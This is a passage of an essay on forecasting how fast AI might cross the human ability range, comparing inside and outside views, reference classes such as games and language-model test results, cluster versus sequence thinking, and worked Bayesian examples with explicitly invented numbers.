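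Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later called the team's method, forecasting from the details of the case, the *inside view*. The *outside view* starts from how similar cases, called the *reference class*, turned out. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue that people tend to treat their problems as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, which makes their forecasts too optimistic. According to *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the American Planning Association has encouraged planners since 2005 to use reference classes alongside their usual methods.

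Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke and says that the outside view gives a rough idea of the answer "if the reference class is properly chosen". That choice was easy for a textbook, but people disagree about which past cases are similar to AI. *Inside outside view*, a page on LessWrong, also mentions that "outside view" can now mean more than a forecast from a class of similar cases. A comparison with one historical episode may be useful, but it has less support than statistics from many textbook projects.

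Hanson and Yudkowsky faced this problem in 2008. Hanson pointed to Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating the economy. Hanson asked why a small team of self-improving AIs should do any better. Yudkowsky asked how Engelbart differed from the two earlier occasions when, in his view, something *had* taken over the world. He meant cases such as the first self-copying molecules and human brains.

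Yudkowsky thought that the best method depends on the problem. Engineers can calculate a moon rocket's path in advance because they can predict each part precisely. The outside view works better for projects like Kahneman's textbook. For something truly new, he expected people who took the outside view to get stuck arguing about which cases are similar. He recommended a "weak inside view", which means thinking through the causes and drawing only rough conclusions, and only where the evidence strongly favours one side. By this standard, he could say that things should speed up, but not that a doubling time should halve. The weak inside view therefore can't support a forecast that AI will cross the human range in a day or a week.

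The outside view can predict fast change. Hanson looked at four times when growth became much faster, with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He extrapolated that the next such transition would take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to every month. Because he had only four cases, he put the probability that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

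A forecaster should therefore try several reference classes and see how much the answer changes.

| Reference class | Time taken | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, Go and draughts | 30–49 years | Single games, and slower growth in computing power |
| The quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 2–3 years from lower champion level to the top | Covers only the top of the range; AI Impacts guesses at least ten years for all of it |
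| ImageNet | 3–4 years | Few people tested, and the task has an answer key |
| Language models on expert tests | About 1–2 years | Often starts above beginner level, and includes only tests where AI reached expert level |
| Hanson's growth transitions | A few years at most | Only four cases, all about growth rather than skill at a task |

The answers range from about one year to 49 years, so using only one of these classes largely determines the forecast.

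### One long chain or several short ones

Karnofsky distinguishes two ways of combining evidence. *Sequence thinking* means putting a best guess for every question into a single model and accepting the result. *Cluster thinking* means considering what each of several perspectives implies and giving more weight to the more robust ones, whose conclusions would probably hold given more information or a better model. An uncertain perspective gets limited weight, however extreme its conclusion. In GiveWell's example, a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another should count no more than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising.

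Using the median is a simple way to stop one extreme estimate from dominating a forecast. Suppose four methods predict crossing times of one day, two years, ten years and forty years. Their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, is 1.2 years, but it would be 5.3 years if the fastest method had predicted one year instead of one day. The median is six years in both cases.

Karnofsky says that successful forecasting systems generally combine several models and avoid giving any one of them too much weight. If one part of such a system differed from the rest by a factor of ten billion, a coding error would be more likely than a great discovery. He also gives the example of a drunk person with an apparently sound argument for jumping from a height. Adjusting the argument's numbers would help little, because the person would be guessing at the adjustments while still drunk.

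Karnofsky also gives the best objection to this. He thinks that careful sequence thinking leads to deeper understanding and to better predictions in radically unfamiliar situations, where patterns from familiar ones may not hold. General AI may well be such a situation. He says he at first resisted some people's views about which global catastrophic risks are most worrying, and later learned that they had researched the subject more thoroughly than he had thought. He believes the world needs more sequence thinking. He claims that cluster thinking leads to better decisions, not that it gives more accurate probabilities.

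This suggests that defenders of the narrow-range argument would need independent support for it, such as experiments in which small changes to an AI's design repeatedly made differences in general ability as large as those between people. A cluster thinker wouldn't give the argument more weight just because nobody has found a flaw in it.

### Whose common sense

Beckstead (2013), in *Common sense as a prior*, recommends believing what a broad group of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and were trying to be accurate. A *prior* is what someone believes before considering new evidence. Beckstead would choose people whose record many others accept as a sign of good judgement, such as success in science or business, rather than people who merely impress you, who are likely to share your blind spots. If these trustworthy people turn out to be bad at a subject, that is a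 reason to trust yourself more only if you have evidence that you are better at it.

Beckstead gives some reasons not to rely too much on how persuasive an argument feels. A brilliant creationist could easily defeat an ordinary high-school student in a debate about evolution, but the student should hardly change his mind, because he knows that other people could defeat him from the opposite side. People can also be right for the wrong reasons. Villagers in Java treated children's night blindness by dripping juice from a lamb's liver into their eyes. They then fed the children the liver, which provided the vitamin A they needed, but didn't consider this part of the treatment. Beckstead therefore tends to give more weight to people's conclusions than to their explanations. He notes that the investor Ray Dalio, in contrast, cared only about people's reasoning.

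Common sense doesn't clearly favour either side of the argument about the human range. It is common sense that people with similar brains can't be very different, but also that geniuses are far from ordinary. Alexander thought common sense supported Yudkowsky's side, yet he begins *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* by saying that people naturally see a big gap between normal people and Einstein.

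Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about which experts to trust. In 2008 Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%. Hanson relied on ideas that economists had already applied to many events, and he said Yudkowsky relied on his own ideas. Hanson therefore thought it was up to Yudkowsky to make the case. Yudkowsky replied that the statistician I. J. Good had proposed the intelligence explosion first, and that many AI researchers believed something similar.

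Beckstead expects people to be most accurate when mistakes are costly and they would benefit soon from being right. People forecasting AI decades ahead have usually not stood to benefit soon. He also thinks his method is weak where people won't consider an argument carefully. Common sense may therefore be a better guide to a claim about next year's models than to one about AI in 2050.

### When to keep a theory and doubt the measurement

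Sometimes a contradictory measurement is wrong. A commenter on Alexander's 2010 post gave the example of watching a magician apparently violate the conservation of matter and still saying it is impossible. Suppose you are 99.99% sure of the law before the show. If the law is true, there is a 1% chance that you would see this anyway, through trickery or error, and a real violation would certainly look this way. After the show, you should still be about 99% sure of the law.

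Scientists can also repeat a mistaken measurement for a long time. Ord and colleagues note that biologists miscounted human chromosomes as 48 instead of 46 for more than thirty years. But respectable theories also fail. Lord Kelvin used the physics of heat to calculate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, when nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which produces extra heat inside the Earth. The true age is about 4.5 billion years, more than a hundred times his estimate.

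It is reasonable to keep a theory despite a contradictory measurement if the theory has already passed many independent tests, as the conservation of matter has in ordinary life. The narrow-range argument has no comparable record. Nobody seems to have used the similarity of human brains to correctly predict a crossing time in advance.

In 2008, Yudkowsky asked what usually happens when someone extends a trend past a change in its causes and reasoning about those causes contradicts the result. He found it hard to think of a historical case. Later in the debate, he said that nobody could have predicted the first self-copying molecule from earlier trends, but he didn't claim that he would have predicted it. The example shows that trends can break without warning, but not that people can predict when they will.

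In this dispute the measurements are fairly secure. Even if the date when chess programs reached beginner level is wrong by five or ten years, they still took decades, not weeks, to cross the human range. Defenders of the narrow-range argument are therefore better off accepting the records from games and arguing that general AI will be different.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose a forecaster starts out 70% confident that the human range is narrow, in the sense that a general AI would need little development effort to cross it. She then learns that AI took decades to cross the range in games. She thinks there was a 90% chance of this if the range is wide. Let *q* be the chance of such slow crossings if the range is narrow. By Bayes' theorem, her new probability that the range is narrow is

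0.7*q* / (0.7*q* + 0.3 × 0.9).

| Her view of games | *q* | New probability of a narrow range |
|---|---|---|
| Games reveal nothing about general AI | 0.9 | 70% |
| Games are a loose guide | 0.5 | 56% |
| Games are a close guide | 0.1 | 21% |

Two people who start with the same belief and accept the same data can end up at 56% and 21% solely because they disagree about how likely slow crossings in games would be if the range were narrow for general AI.

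The forecaster also has to avoid counting the same evidence several times. Suppose she has five slow games and takes *q* to be 0.5. If she treated them as independent, she would multiply the probabilities together:

0.7 × 0.5⁵ / (0.7 × 0.5⁵ + 0.3 × 0.9⁵) ≈ 0.11.

Treating the five games as independent would wrongly lower her estimate to 11%, because if one is a poor guide to general AI, the others probably are too. If the five are worth only as much as two independent cases, her estimate should be 42%, and if they are worth three, it should be 29%.

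The dispute is mostly about relevance and independence, and very little about whether the data are accurate. For example, the forecaster who considers games a close guide ended up at 21%. If she now allows a 5% chance that the records are bad enough to have shown slow crossings 90% of the time regardless of the truth, her *q* rises from 0.1 to 0.14 and her answer rises to 27%. Changing her mind about whether games are relevant could raise her answer to 56% or more.

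Evidence for a narrow range needs the same treatment. Suppose the forecaster, who is 56% confident that the range is narrow, learns that language models went from well below experts to expert level on some tests in one to two years. If she thinks this was twice as likely under a narrow range as under a wide one, she should raise her confidence to 72%. But fast-growing computing power could have produced such quick progress even if the range is wide. If she puts the probability of that progress at 80% under a narrow range and 60% under a wide one, she should raise her confidence only to 63%.

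### A procedure, tried on AI researchers

These rules can be combined into a procedure:

1. Define the forecast precisely enough that people would agree on when the event had happened.
2. Write out the steps of each argument and estimate the chance that the whole argument works.
3. For each measurement, note how it differs from the thing you are forecasting, and whether this should make the forecast faster or slower.
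4. Try several reference classes, and group together those that share the same causes.
5. Make a separate forecast from each argument or group of data, give more weight to the more robust ones, and combine them.
6. Compare the result with the views of informed people.
7. Decide in advance which results would change the weights.

Forecasters might ask how long AI will take to improve from the level of the median researcher at a leading AI company to that of the best one. A panel of experts could judge complete research projects without knowing who did them. The period would start when the panel likes the AI's projects as much as the median researcher's, and end when it prefers them to the best researcher's.

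The similarity of human brains is a reason to expect a short wait, but that argument has only about a 41% chance of working. AI might also speed up AI research, which would shorten the wait whether or not human brains are similar.

The measurements also need adjusting to apply to research. At 60 Elo points per doubling of computing power, closing the 1,300-point gap between an average chess player and a world champion takes about 22 doublings, or roughly nine years if computing power grows fivefold a year. Language models took about two years to close similar gaps on science questions and in programming contests. Research will probably take longer than that because people have to judge it.

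A forecaster might turn this into the following estimates. The weights and percentages are again only illustrations.

| Basis | Weight | Under 1 year | 1–5 years | Over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar brains | 10% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| AI speeds up research | 20% | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| Language models on human tests | 40% | 15% | 65% | 20% |
| Games, adjusted for faster growth in computing power | 30% | 10% | 20% | 70% |
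| Combined | 100% | 23% | 44% | 33% |

Doubling the weight on similar brains, and shrinking the other weights in proportion, raises the chance of a wait under one year only from 23% to 27%. Dropping games has a larger effect, cutting the chance of a wait over five years from 33% to 17%. She would therefore learn more by studying whether games are a good guide to research than by revisiting the argument about brains.

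A forecaster who compares her forecast with other people's should keep two numbers, one based on her own reading of the evidence and one that also takes account of other people's views. *In defence of epistemic modesty* gives an example in which the first is 80% and the second is 60%. It recommends usually publishing the first, because if everyone published the second, anyone who averaged the forecasts would count the same opinions more than once.

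Finally, she can work out in advance how a slow year would change her forecast. Suppose AI matches the median researcher and a year later still hasn't passed the best one. The chance that going from median to best takes one to five years becomes 57% (44/77), and the chance that it takes more than five becomes 43%. Her weights should change too, because this outcome had a different probability under each of the four forecasts. It had only a 40% chance under the similar-brains argument, so the weight on that argument would fall from 10% to about 5%, while the weight on games would rise from 30% to 35%.
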